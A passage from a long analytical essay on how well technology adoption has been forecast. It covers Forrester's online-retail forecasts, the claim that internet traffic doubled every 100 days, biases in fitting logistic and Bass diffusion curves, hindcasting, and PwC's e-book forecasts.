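So the 1999 forecast was either 2.6 times the outcome or 30% above it. Even by Forrester's own count of what happened, the most generous measure, both forecasts were too high, and the later one was further off. Forrester's 1998 forecast was $108 billion for 2003, including travel. The firm's later counts for that year were $114 billion, in Apparel News' *Online Sales Exceed $100 Billion*, and $95.7 billion, in a 2003 Forrester release, which puts the log error between −0.05 and +0.12. By Forrester's own measure, its long-range forecasts got steadily worse as the boom went on.

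Whether most respondents to one 1999 poll forecast online sales correctly depends on how online retail is defined. The US Chamber of Commerce and the accounting firm KPMG polled 150 policymakers, executives and heads of associations at a conference on taxing online sales, InternetNews reported. Asked about online retail sales in 2001, 19% expected more than $100 billion, 53% expected $50 to $100 billion, 21% expected $25 to $50 billion and 7% expected less. The Census figure was $33.5 billion, so 72% of respondents were too high. But The Media Leader's *US Ecommerce Estimates & Forecasts* gives a Shop.org and Forrester count, including travel, of $76 billion for 2002, up 48% from 2001. That implies about $51 billion for 2001, just inside the range that most respondents chose.

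The Census Bureau also revises its figures. It periodically adjusts the quarterly estimates to fit its annual survey of retailers, and its *Explanation of Benchmark Revisions for Quarterly Retail E-commerce Sales* (2008) describes one adjustment that changed the numbers back to 1999. The 2004 figure has changed little, from a first estimate of $69.2 billion, according to InternetNews' *Gov’s E-Commerce Stats Surging*, to $70.3 billion now. The 2019 figure has changed more, from $598.0 billion in an early Census table reproduced by ICSC, a trade group for shopping centres, to $571.2 billion in the Bureau's *Annual Retail Trade Survey Shows Impact of Online Shopping on Retail Sales* (2022) and $554.0 billion now. Forrester's forecast of $480 billion for 2019 therefore scores −0.14 against the current figure, compared with −0.22 against the early one.

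### Splitting the error into a starting point and a growth rate

A five-year sales forecast combines an estimate of current sales with an assumption about growth, and either can be wrong. Late in 2000, Forrester estimated that year's online sales at $44.8 billion, while the Census Bureau's total is $27.2 billion. That gap accounts for +0.50 of the +1.11 error in the forecast for 2005, or nearly half. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in what Forrester and the Census Bureau counted as online sales.

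The other +0.61 came from growth. Forrester assumed sales would grow 43% a year, but they grew 27%. Forrester's forecasts look rather different when compared on growth rates, which avoid most of the trouble with definitions as long as travel and the other extras grew at roughly the same rate as the rest.

| Forrester's forecast | Period | Growth forecast (a year) | Growth in the Census series (a year) |
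|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2000–2005 | 43% | 27% |
| 2003 | 2003–2008 | 19% | 20% |
| 2005 | 2005–2010 | 14% | 13% |
| 2006 | 2006–2011 | 15% | 12% |
| 2008 | 2007–2012 | 14% | 11% |
| 2010 | 2009–2014 | 10% | 16% |
| 2012 | 2011–2016 | 10% | 14% |
| 2015 | 2015–2019 | 9% | 14% |

The forecasts from 2003 and 2005 were very accurate. In 2005, Forrester forecast $329 billion in online sales for 2010, including $119 billion for travel. The remaining $210 billion is 26% above the Census Bureau's figure, almost entirely because Forrester was already counting more sales than the Bureau in 2005.

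A forecast can be accurate in total but wrong about individual categories. In 2003 Forrester expected online food and drink sales to reach $17.4 billion by 2008. Its October 2006 projections, which the U.S. Census Bureau reprinted in its statistical yearbook, put 2008 grocery sales at $8.4 billion, and its January 2008 projections, in the next yearbook, put them at $7.3 billion. Other categories must have made up the difference, but the accurate total would not have helped an online grocer who had planned around the 2003 forecast.

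The forecasts from 2006 and 2008 were too high partly because of the recession. Online sales grew 21% in 2007, then 4% in 2008 and 3% in 2009. The next forecasts were made just after this slowdown. In March 2010, Forrester expected growth of 10% a year. The same month, eMarketer forecast sales of $233.9 billion in 2014, with growth slowing to 8.2% that year as online shopping matured, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Online retail spending regains double-digit growth* (2010). Sales in 2014 grew 14%, to $291.9 billion.

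Forrester then kept forecasting roughly the same growth rate for years. Digital Commerce 360 (2012) reported Forrester's forecast of $327 billion for 2016. Forrester's *US Online Retail Sales To Reach $370 Billion By 2017* followed in 2013, and its *Online Retail Sales To Top $480 Billion By 2019* in 2015. All three forecasts were 13% to 15% too low. In 2016 Forrester predicted more than $500 billion for 2020. The pandemic pushed that year's sales to $784.6 billion, but it doesn't explain the whole miss, because sales had already passed $500 billion in 2019.

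The record therefore fits a pattern in which forecasts are too low before take-off, too high near the market's peak and slightly low afterwards, interrupted by the recession. A plausible explanation is that forecasters start from recent growth and assume it will fade. Online sales had grown about fivefold between 1998 and 2000, so a forecast of 43% a year must have seemed cautious. After 2009, a forecast of 10% probably seemed realistic. In both cases the forecasters were right that growth would change but misjudged how much, and their estimates seem to have stayed too close to recent growth.

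### How few independent forecasts there are

The thirteen rows are weaker evidence than thirteen independent forecasts would be, because they come from two firms that covered the same market, talked to the same retailers and read each other's numbers in the same newspapers. In the four low forecasts of 1995 and 1997, the two firms failed to foresee the same surge, and they made the four high ones during the same boom. Forrester's forecasts from 2010 to 2015 are updates of one outlook with overlapping target years, so together they should count for little more than one miss.

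The later forecasts aren't fully independent of the outcomes either. Digital Commerce 360 reported in 2012 that Forrester derived its estimates from the Census Bureau's monthly retail figures. Forrester's number for 2012 was $226 billion and the Census total is now $227.5 billion, so the match is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Because the 2012 figures are so close, the shortfall in 2016 comes almost entirely from the growth Forrester forecast after 2012.

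Forecasters outside the pair don't always fit the pattern. Late in 1998, eMarketer expected worldwide online shopping revenue of $14.8 billion in 2000, $22 billion in 2001 and $35.3 billion in 2002, according to InternetNews' *Report Forecasts 784% Increase in Online Shopping Revenues*. Sales in the United States alone were higher in all three years, at $27.2 billion, $33.5 billion and $43.5 billion. eMarketer's forecast was therefore too low even for 2002, well after the crash, while its rivals' forecasts for 2003 were too high. Jupiter's January 2004 forecast of $117 billion for 2008, reported by The Washington Times (2004), was also too low, even though there was a recession that year.

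The evidence is limited to one market in one country, where forecasters expected too much growth when they had just seen fast growth and too little when they had just seen slow growth. It comes from perhaps three separate episodes, and some of the evidence from the first survives only because a journalist was collecting mistaken forecasts.

### The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days

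A much larger error came from treating a short burst of growth as permanent. In the late 1990s, executives at WorldCom, a telecommunications company that owned one of the biggest internet networks, said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. That rate is equivalent to growing about 12.5-fold in a year. The US Commerce Department repeated the claim in an April 1998 report.

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T Labs, and his colleague Kerry Coffman checked the claim by estimating how much data the main American networks could carry and how much of that capacity was in use. They concluded in 1998 that traffic had grown at about the claimed rate in 1995 and 1996, but by 1997 had returned to roughly doubling each year, as it had in the early 1990s.

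The claim was therefore about two years out of date rather than invented. A one-year traffic projection based on it would have been about six times too high, a log error of +1.84. A three-year projection would have been nearly 250 times too high, a log error of +5.5, compared with Forrester's +1.11. When the growth rate is wrong, the signed log error grows in proportion to the horizon, so a telecommunications company planning cables for the next five years had far more to lose from the mistake than one buying equipment for the next six months.

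Traffic was also hard for outsiders to check. An official series covered online sales from 1999, but each carrier knew only its own traffic. WorldCom had an interest in traffic estimates because it sold network capacity. Odlyzko worked for a competitor, so he wasn't disinterested either, but he and Coffman published their reasoning, so others could challenge it.

### Households online

Forrester's forecasts of how many households would use the internet were more accurate than its forecasts of how much they would spend. In 2000 Forrester's *eCommerce Bustles As The PC Era Finally Yields To The Internet-Savvy Population* predicted that more than half of American households would be online by 2001. The Census Bureau found internet access in 41.5% of homes in 2000 and in just over 50% in September 2001.

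Forrester's forecast that "more than one-half" of households would be online in 2001 was correct, but fairly easy to get right. It looked only about a year ahead, and Forrester had just surveyed 90,000 households in the United States and Canada. Forrester also defined online households more loosely than the Census Bureau did, since it expected much of their growth to come from people who went online at work or school. If those households count, the true share in 2001 was higher than the Census figure, and the forecast was correct by a wider margin.

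The 1999 shopping forecast can be tested in more detail because Forrester published the two figures behind it. It expected 49 million households to shop online in 2004 and spend $3,738 each. In its 2003 release, the firm expected nearly 5 million new shopping households a year, reaching 63 million in 2008, which implies about 38 million in 2003 and 43 million in 2004. By this rough estimate, the household forecast was 14% too high. The forecast of spending per household was also about 14% too high if the $184 billion total included travel, but about 80% too high if it didn't.

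Forrester thus forecast adoption tolerably well five years ahead. Its forecast of intensity of use, here dollars per household, is more doubtful, and depended on people changing what they bought online. Forrester had expected shoppers to move from books and convenience items to routine purchases such as groceries, but in 2003 it estimated online sales of food and drink at just $3.7 billion.

### Did the firms have a reason to exaggerate?

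Joel Steckel, who chaired the marketing department at New York University's business school, pointed out in NYU Stern's *Forecasting Online Shopping* (2000) that the research firms sold reports or consulting to the internet retailers whose market they were forecasting. A huge forecast attracted attention, and it might also tempt new companies into online retailing, which would give the firms more potential clients.

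Steckel was equally unhappy that forecasters kept their methods secret. Forrester did not explain how it had reached $184 billion. Gartner had forecast that online purchasing would rise from $20.5 billion in 1999 to $147 billion in 2003, and Steckel phoned repeatedly without getting an informative account of its method. In May 2000 Gartner told a Wall Street Journal reporter that it was cutting the forecast by about 35%, but Steckel still found the original on its website in mid-September. The original scores +0.97 against the Census series, and the reduced version would still score about +0.54.

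Exaggeration doesn't work well as a general explanation, because the same firms, with the same kind of clients, forecast too low in 1997 and again after 2010. This doesn't rule out Steckel's explanation, since $7.2 billion was an exciting number in 1997 and a firm could have exaggerated and still fallen short. But in that case the incentive to exaggerate explains very little about the direction of the error, so a reader can't use it to decide whether to adjust a forecast up or down. The incentive better explains why a number stays in circulation after its author has stopped believing it.

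Sponsorship may also have affected estimates of current sales. Tech Monitor noted that the study behind the $13 billion estimate for 1998 had the retail industry's backing and played down the retailers' lack of profits. Steckel found that estimates of online sales in 1999 ran from $3.9 billion, by the Direct Marketing Association, to $36 billion, by the Boston Consulting Group. Different definitions must explain some of this ninefold gap, but the range also let companies choose a flattering starting point.

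Steckel also made his own forecasts, with a published method. He used a diffusion model, which assumes that a few people adopt an innovation because of the mass media and others then copy them. He fitted it to Census and survey data on people who had already bought computers, gone online or shopped online. He forecast the number of buyers instead of revenue because he wanted a simpler target, and revenue also depends on how much each buyer spends.

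The professor expected the number of online buyers to rise by 150 to 200% within five years. Forrester counted 17 million households shopping online in 1999 and about 43 million in 2004, a rise of roughly 150%, at the bottom of his range. His forecast did well, though this compares his individual buyers with Forrester's households. Its accuracy does little to support his criticism of Forrester, which had forecast a 188% rise in households, also within his range.

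Steckel did worse on internet access, which he wrongly said was approaching a plateau. The Census data showed fewer new users each year, and a market research firm had found that a third of American adults saw no need for the internet. Yet home access passed half of households the following year, and the share of adults online kept rising. He had also argued that the most optimistic sales forecasts would fail because they did not account for the plateau. Those forecasts did fail, but not because internet access had plateaued.

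## Why early adoption curves mislead

Forrester and Jupiter had to guess how quickly growth in online sales would slow, and they often guessed wrong. A more disciplined method is to fit an S-shaped curve to the first few years of data and use it to predict later years. On such a curve, adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens towards a maximum, called the *ceiling*. These curves usually fit the complete history of a successful product well. They are much less useful when only the first few years are available, because early data are a good guide to how fast adoption is growing but provide almost no information about the ceiling.

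### The logistic curve and the Bass model

The simplest S-shaped curve is the *logistic curve*, which comes from this equation:

dy/dt = k × y × (1 − y/L)

Here y is the share of the population that has adopted by time t, dy/dt is the speed at which that share is rising, k is the growth rate at the start and L is the ceiling. While y is tiny compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and adoption grows exponentially. As y approaches L, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. Adoption rises fastest when it is exactly halfway to the ceiling. If the share today is y₀, the share t years from now is:

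y(t) = L ÷ (1 + (L/y₀ − 1) × e^(−kt))

Behind the equation is a theory of word of mouth. People adopt because they come across others who already have, so the number of new adopters depends on how many people can pass the habit on and how many are left to catch it. Nobody in this theory adopts first, so a logistic curve can't start from zero. (The Fisher–Pry model applies the same curve to the share of a market that a new product takes from an old one.)

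In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), the marketing scholar Frank Bass allowed for people who adopt without copying anybody. The *Bass model* starts from the *hazard* of adoption, the chance per year that someone who will eventually adopt, but hasn't yet, does so now:

hazard = p + q × F

F is the fraction of all eventual adopters who have already adopted. The *coefficient of innovation*, p, is the part of the hazard that doesn't depend on other people, such as the effect of advertising. The *coefficient of imitation*, q, measures how strongly existing adopters influence the rest. The number of people who will ever adopt is m, so the number of adopters at any moment is m × F. If p is zero, the Bass model becomes a logistic curve with growth rate q and ceiling m.

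*The Bass Model*, by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, gives the example of a room temperature control unit with p = 0.1, q = 0.41 and 16 million eventual buyers. In the first year, each potential buyer has about a 10% chance of buying one. Once half own one, each of the others has about a 30% chance per year. If q is smaller than p, sales are highest at launch and then fall, as they do for blockbuster films.

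Bass tested the model on historical sales of eleven consumer durables and found that it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well. But it relies on the strong assumptions that the ceiling on adoption is fixed, that everyone can come into contact with everyone else, and that sales of one product don't depend on the spread of another. The last assumption fits online shopping poorly, because people first needed computers and internet connections. The basic model also covers only first purchases, so even a perfect forecast wouldn't show how much people use the product.

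Choosing between the two models may matter less than it seems. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) fits both to the growth of home solar installations and finds that they describe it equally well. The estimate of p is consistent with zero.

### Two ceilings that look the same at first

Suppose two technologies are each at 2% adoption today and growing at a rate of 0.7 a year, so adoption roughly doubles each year at first. One will stop at 30% of the population and the other at 90%. The last column shows a third technology that will also stop at 90% but is growing slightly more slowly.

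| Years from now | Ceiling 30%, growth 0.7 | Ceiling 90%, growth 0.7 | Ceiling 90%, growth 0.635 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 3.8% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 11.1% | 14.1% | 11.9% |
| 4 | 16.2% | 24.5% | 20.1% |
| 6 | 24.8% | 54.2% | 45.6% |
| 10 | 29.6% | 86.5% | 83.6% |

After two years, adoption of the first two technologies differs by less than one percentage point. A survey of 1,000 adults has a margin of error of about 1.6 points at that level, so it couldn't reliably distinguish them. A forecaster who assumed a 90% ceiling when the true ceiling was 30% would have a signed log error of only +0.12 after two years, but +0.78 after six.

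The comparison also makes forecasting look easier than it is, because a real forecaster wouldn't know the growth rate exactly. The third technology stays within a percentage point of the first for three years, and a survey of that size has a good chance of telling them apart only in the fourth. By then the 30% technology is past its halfway mark.

Even perfect early data may not show where adoption will level off. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes a curve that grows purely exponentially until adoption reaches half the ceiling and only then starts to slow. Unlimited, error-free measurements from the first half of that curve would not show where the ceiling is. Sandberg and colleagues think something similar can happen whenever early adopters differ from everybody else, because the early data then come entirely from people whose behaviour is a poor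 guide to the rest.

American internet use is an example. Pew's surveys found 14% of adults online in 1995 and 52% in 2000. A logistic curve has three unknowns, so one with any ceiling above 52% can pass through both points. A ceiling of 97%, today's figure, gives 76% for 2003, but Pew found 61%. A ceiling of 64% gives the correct figure. A forecaster who fitted all three points in 2003 would have wrongly concluded that internet use had almost stopped growing, roughly the mistake Joel Steckel made about home access in 2000.

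Using the true ceiling on adoption gives the worse forecast for 2003 because the second half of a logistic curve mirrors the first, but Americans who came late to the internet adopted it much more slowly than the early users. Those early users were disproportionately young, so a curve fitted to their adoption was bound to overestimate how quickly older people would go online.

### The errors in fitted ceilings

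*Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 1997) begins with two odd patterns in published Bass estimates. The estimated ceiling was often close to the number of people who had adopted by the end of the data. The estimate of q, the strength of imitation, tended to fall as researchers added later data.

"Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models" (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 1997) refits the Bass model to twelve innovations, adding later observations step by step. On average, when observed adoption rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%, the imitation coefficient (q) fell by about 10% and the innovation coefficient (p) rose by about 15%. If that relationship held over a longer stretch, a doubling of adoption would raise the estimated ceiling by about 40%, so the predicted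 final level would keep rising as adoption approached it.

This might only mean that the Bass model was wrong for those products, so Van den Bulte and Lilien also fitted the model to data simulated from the model itself. They found changes of about the same size. In conditions typical of marketing, the estimates of the ceiling and p could be 20% too low, and the estimate of q 30% too high. A forecaster might then expect a product that would eventually reach half of all households to level off too early, at 40%.

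Their explanation is *ill-conditioning*, meaning the data contain too little information for the number of quantities the model has to estimate. A low ceiling with strong imitation and a high ceiling with weak imitation produce nearly the same early curve, so a little noise can change the estimate a lot. The bias depends on how noisy the data are, how many observations there are and how far adoption still has to go. When they tried a more flexible model on six innovations, the estimates changed even more as data accumulated.

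It is hard to tell from one data set how much room a market has left to grow. The study of home solar panels estimated a capacity only 6% above the 112,086 installations recorded by the end of May 2024, and presents this as a sign that the market is nearly full. That may be correct, but Van den Bulte and Lilien would expect an estimate just above the latest figure even if the market still had plenty of room.

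The direction of the error, however, depends on the shape of the data, as Bemmaor and Lee (2002) found in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*. If adoption has a longer tail of latecomers than the Bass model allows, the estimated ceiling tends to start too high and fall as data accumulate. If the data are skewed the other way, it tends to start too low and rise. Their more flexible model forecast real products better than the Bass model one period ahead, but its accuracy fell faster at two and three periods.

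People who fit S-curves have reported for years that the fits tend to set the ceiling too low. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, wrote that he had made between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic fits, and that any fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows. Even with data covering about half the curve and errors of about 10% on each point, he expected the forecast ceiling to be off by up to 20% either way, at 95% confidence. His remedy is to fit the curve several times with different weights on the data and keep the highest ceiling "within reason". His forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates using this method was still 18% too low ten years later, though he noted that this was within his expected error. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, recommends the same remedy but says only that fits are "often" biased towards a low ceiling.

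Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth will soon meet resistance. They observe that early estimates drift towards twice the current level. In the example above, the forecast ceiling after two years would be about 14%, whether the technology eventually reaches 30% or 90%.

Lilien and colleagues recommend setting the ceiling from outside the sales data, for instance by asking people what they intend to buy, and using the sales data only to estimate p and q. This removes the hardest part of the estimation, but *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history* (Vartanova, Selling and colleagues, 2026) reports that surveys of purchase intentions overestimate how many people adopt. The forecaster may therefore replace a ceiling that is too low with one that is too high.

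A forecaster who ignores the ceiling does much worse. Extending the 0.7 growth rate for six years from a 2% start gives 133% of the population. Whether an early forecast is too high or too low therefore depends partly on the method. Extending recent growth overshoots, while a curve fitted to the same years usually flattens too soon.

### Hindcasting

A curve that fits past data well may still forecast poorly, so forecasters need another way to estimate how wide the range of outcomes should be. *Hindcasting* does this by repeating the forecast from many past dates, each time using only the data up to that date, and measuring how far off it was. The spread of those errors becomes the interval around the new forecast.

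Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a deliberately simple forecasting rule on the cost of technologies such as transistors, solar panels and industrial chemicals. The rule assumed that the average yearly change in the logarithm of the cost over the previous five years would continue. They applied it at every possible starting year in each technology's history and compared the forecasts with the actual cost in each later year, up to twenty years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. Because some costs fluctuate much more than others, they divided each error by the recent volatility of that technology's cost before pooling the results.

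They also worked out how the errors ought to grow. If τ is the number of years ahead and m is now the number of past yearly changes in the average, the expected squared error is proportional to:

τ + τ²/m

Farmer and Lafond trace forecast errors to two sources. Random shocks accumulate over time, and a slightly wrong growth rate produces an error that grows in proportion to the horizon, as it did for the people who thought internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. When the growth rate is estimated from five past changes, the typical error ten years ahead is five times the typical error one year ahead. The real errors grew with the horizon in roughly this way, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simplest version of the theory predicted. Farmer and Lafond got a good match after allowing for shocks that tend to persist from one year to the next. They could then attach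 probabilities to a forecast, such as a roughly 5% chance that solar panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

The same procedure can be applied to adoption. A small example uses the Census figures for online retail and the rule that sales will grow by the same factor over the next four years as over the last four. At the end of 2004, the rule gives $182 billion for 2008, but actual sales were $138.1 billion, a log error of +0.27. At the end of 2008, it gives $271 billion for 2012, but actual sales were $227.5 billion, an error of +0.18. At the end of 2012, it gives $375 billion for 2016, within about 3% of actual sales. A real hindcast would use the figures as first published, since the Census Bureau later revised them, and would need far more than three errors from one series to give a usable interval.

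Farmer and Lafond's formula does not apply to adoption, because their model lets a cost keep falling by a steady percentage indefinitely, while adoption cannot pass 100% and often stops well short. For the technologies with ceilings of 30% and 90%, the log error from assuming the wrong ceiling grows quickly through the steep part of the curve and then settles at about +1.10, because the higher ceiling is three times the lower. The error depends on the share already reached when the forecast is made as well as on the horizon. Someone hindcasting adoption would therefore have to group the errors by that share, which would leave fewer cases in each group.

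Selection bias is another problem. Farmer and Lafond collected data on 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no significant improvement over the full record. A forecaster at the start of those records could not have known which technologies to drop, so the study's forecast intervals are probably too narrow for a technology whose prospects are still in doubt. The problem is worse for adoption forecasts, because hardly anyone keeps long records of products that flopped. Lilien and colleagues warn of a "success bias" when forecasters learn from products that caught on.

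Forecasters can get more series by treating each country as a separate case. In *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues project the world's wind and solar capacity from the paths of countries that adopted early. They found that national growth tends to be fairly steady for long periods, with occasional pulses, rather than following a smooth S-curve. Their method produces a range of outcomes, and the COP28 climate summit's pledge to triple renewables by 2030 lies near the 95th percentile. Countries share manufacturers, prices and world events, so fifty national series provide considerably less evidence than fifty independent ones.

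### Which year counts as the start

Many comparisons line technologies up by years since launch, but the internet has several reasonable launch dates. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, date its invention to 1983, while the web dates from 1989. When Pew found half of American adults online in 2000, the internet was 17 or 11 years old, depending on which date is used.

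When growth is fast, a small change in the start date can make a technology's adoption look much faster or slower. The faster of the 90% technologies goes from 2% to 39% adoption in five years. If the count starts two years earlier, perhaps at a laboratory demonstration, adoption is only 14% after five years. An advocate can make a new technology look unusually quick by dating it from its first popular product and dating the older one from its invention. Anyone comparing AI assistants with the PC or the internet has to choose a start date for each.

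Dating technologies by one consistent rule helps, but age can still be a weak guide to ownership. Vartanova and colleagues dated 65 consumer technologies from the year consumer-grade versions first reached the American market. They then predicted the share of their survey respondents who owned each technology from its age alone, leaving that technology out of the fitting, and were off by 14.4 percentage points on average. Adding people's ratings of qualities such as usefulness and ease of use cut the error to 12.0 points. Ratings from an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, cut it to 7.1, but the model had probably learned from its training data which products had become common.

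A better comparison measures how long each technology took to get from one share of adults to another, say from 10% to 50%, without relying on the launch date. This works only if the surveys define users the same way and the new technology has already passed the upper mark. Lilien and colleagues say the simplest way to fit the Bass model doesn't need a launch date either, although some more sophisticated methods do.

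### Arrival and depth of use

Even a curve with the right ceiling and start date shows only how many people have adopted a technology. Comin and Mestieri separated when a technology arrives in a country from how heavily the country goes on to use it. They studied 25 technologies invented over two centuries, from the spinning spindle to the internet, and compared each one's diffusion curves across 139 countries after allowing for differences in income. A curve further to the right means the technology arrived later, and they call the delay between invention and arrival the *adoption lag*. If the curve is lower in the long run, the country uses the technology less intensively.

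Average adoption lags have shrunk from 130 years for spindles to 14 years for PCs and 6 years for the internet. Lags fell faster outside the West, so poorer countries have been catching up. Comin (2016) concluded that mobile phones and the internet reached rich and poor countries within a few years of each other.

The gap in intensity of use, however, was wider for newer technologies. In Comin and Mestieri's fitted trend, non-Western countries used a technology invented in 1820 about 55% as intensively as Western countries did, and one invented in 1983 only about a quarter as intensively. The trend accounts for only 11% of the variation among non-Western countries, but it held up under several changes to their method, including letting the shape of the curve differ between countries.

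The estimates of arrival also depend on the start date. Comin and Mestieri measured each country's lag from 1983 to the year the internet took off there, which they could estimate roughly from the data. If they had counted from 1969, when the internet's predecessor ARPANET first linked computers, the average lag would have been about 20 years. On their logarithmic scale, a diffusion curve bends in the years after a technology arrives and then straightens out, and researchers can't tell when the technology arrived from the straight part alone. Only 65% of their estimates met their tests of plausibility and precision, and most of the implausible ones came from cases with no data on the early, curved part.

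Their "intensity" is broader than use per adopter, which is what matters for AI assistants. It measures things like the number of computers or the tons of steel relative to the size of the economy, so a country can score low because few people have computers or because those who do have only one. Still, their work is a reason not to treat quick arrival as a sign of heavy use. Short lags also weaken forecasts that rely on early-adopting countries. When a technology reaches most of the world within a few years, forecasters elsewhere have little time to learn from the leading countries.

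## Forecasts that print would disappear

The Fisher–Pry model fits a logistic curve to a new product's share of combined sales, such as e-books' share of all book sales, rather than to the number of people using it. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, found that it fitted a wide variety of past substitutions remarkably well:

ln(F ÷ (1 − F)) = a × (t − t₀)

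F is the new product's share of the market, so F ÷ (1 − F) is its sales divided by the old product's. The logarithm of that ratio, the *log odds*, rises in a straight line over time. The slope, a, measures how fast the new product takes over, and t₀ is the year when each product has half the market. Going from 10% to 50% of the market takes as long as going from 50% to 90%.

Two points determine a straight line, so a forecaster needs only a few years of sales figures to predict when an old product will be nearly gone. In *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (1978), Marchetti, Nakicenovic and colleagues applied the method to about 300 cases, treating wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power as technologies competing for one market. Using only data from 1900 to 1920, they reconstructed the world's energy mix for the next 50 years. The main error, for natural gas,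 was about 7%.

The method assumes that a newcomer with a few percent of the market will go on to win all of it. This is the assumption that fails most often, and it failed in Marchetti and colleagues' own data, where no fuel ever took the whole market. The most successful fuels peaked at 60 to 70% because a newer fuel arrived before they could take the rest. Old fuels don't always decline as predicted either. In the model, coal was a declining technology that no newcomer would affect, but its share of world energy rose in the 2000s as China industrialised.

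A forecaster can assume a ceiling below 100%, but it is hard to estimate from early sales. Most people who predicted the end of print didn't try to estimate one.

### E-books were always four years from overtaking print

PwC, the accounting and consulting firm, made at least four forecasts of how quickly e-books would spread in the United States. *Two Studies See Healthy Book Market Ahead* (Milliot, 2000) reported the earliest, in which PwC expected spending on electronic trade books (books for general readers) to rise from $53 million in 2000 to $2.7 billion in 2004. PwC was counting on a large increase in the number of reading devices. In a forecast published at about the same time, the investment bank Veronis Suhler did not expect consumer e-book sales to grow dramatically by 2004.

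Veronis Suhler was right, since Amazon did not release the Kindle until late 2007. Trade e-books brought in $3.04 billion in 2012, according to the BookStats industry survey. Sales grew by about 30% that year, so annual sales probably first passed $2.7 billion then, eight years later than PwC had forecast.

PwC's next three forecasts followed the Kindle boom, and each put the crossover from print to e-books four years away. In 2012 the firm expected e-books to account for half of consumer book spending by 2016, according to infoDOCKET's *What Will the Global eBook Market Look Like in 2016* (2012). In 2013 it expected e-books to pass print by 2017, according to paidContent's *PwC* (2013). In 2014 a PwC partner told Publishers Weekly that consumer books would reach a "tipping point" in 2018.

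| PwC's forecast | Target year | What PwC expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2004 | $2.7bn of electronic trade books | Sales reached that level in about 2012 |
| 2012 | 2016 | E-books half of consumer book spending | About 10% of trade revenue in 2025 |
| 2013 | 2017 | $8.2bn of consumer e-books, or 51% of sales | About 14% of trade revenue at reporting publishers |
| 2014 | 2018 | Consumer print sales down to $7.95bn | Print trade revenue of about $16.6bn in 2025 |

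By PwC's count, e-books made up $3.35 billion of the $15.2 billion consumer book market in 2012, or 22%. A Fisher–Pry line through that point and the 2013 forecast of 51% for 2017 reaches 89% in 2025. According to the Association of American Publishers' *AAP StatShot Annual Report*, e-books brought in $2.2 billion across the whole industry in 2025, so they cannot have made up more than about 10% of the $21.7 billion in trade revenue, while print made up 76.3%.

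The outcome for 2017 is less certain. *Gutenberg's Revenge* (2018), an article in PwC's magazine strategy+business, puts the revenue of the nearly 1,200 publishers that report to the association at $1.1 billion from e-books and $7.6 billion from trade books of all kinds. Many sellers of e-books don't report, so comparing shares is fairer to PwC than comparing dollar amounts. PwC forecast an e-book share of 51%, and the reporting publishers had about 14%, for a signed log error of +1.26.

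PwC did better with print sales worldwide. In 2014 it expected people to spend $46.0 billion on printed and audio consumer books in 2018. It later estimated that they spent $47.8 billion in 2017 and expected slow growth after that. The two estimates may use different exchange rates, but they suggest that the firm's worst error was in the country where e-books had already taken off. According to Price (2013), in *PwC*, the firm forecast that e-books would make up 38% of North American book sales in 2017, but only 17% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa and 6% in Latin America.

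In Britain, PwC forecast that consumer e-book sales would reach £1 billion by 2018 while print sales fell by a third to £912 million. The Independent's *E-books to overtake printed books by 2018, report says* also quoted Tim Waterstone, founder of the bookshop chain Waterstones, who said that e-books' share was already declining in America and that Britain would follow. A reader in 2014 had some reason to discount his opinion, since he had made his living selling printed books, but he was right about the direction. In 2016 British publishers' consumer e-book sales fell 17% and their print sales rose 8%.

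### Why e-books stalled

Price is probably part of the explanation. Until late 2014, Amazon had pressed publishers to charge no more than $9.99 for an e-book. According to The Conversation, the big American publishers then renegotiated their terms and raised prices, and e-book income fell for those that went above $9.99. By 2018, Amazon was selling Bill Clinton and James Patterson's novel *The President Is Missing* for $14.99 as an e-book and $12.38 in paperback. Music and film subscribers, by contrast, paid about $10 a month for more than they could ever have bought on disc. The biggest publishers kept their books out of the equivalent subscription services.

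The stall therefore reflects publishers' decisions as well as readers' preferences, and a model that uses only past market shares cannot predict those decisions. Some publishers knowingly gave up sales to limit Amazon's power. Wischenbart's *How high ebook prices challenge ebook growth* made a similar point about Europe by comparing PwC's optimistic 2014 forecasts with the prices that publishers there were charging.

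Digital adoption also varied by type of book. In 2014 PwC's Chris Lederer observed that romance and science fiction were ahead of other categories, and he expected nonfiction, children's books and books with colour photographs to start catching up. They mostly did not. In 2025, digital formats, including audiobooks, accounted for nearly 29% of adult book sales but only 7.7% of children's, according to Publishers Weekly. Lederer assumed the slow categories were only delayed, and a forecaster who had taken them as evidence of a limit would have been much more accurate.

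People in the book trade also say that readers like paper. The publishers' association pointed to the feel and smell of books and the pleasure of displaying them, and Jim Milliot of Publishers Weekly suggested that office workers don't want to go home to another screen. These explanations are plausible, but people gave them after watching print recover. They also can't explain much of the timing, because books felt and smelled the same in 2010, when e-book sales were soaring.

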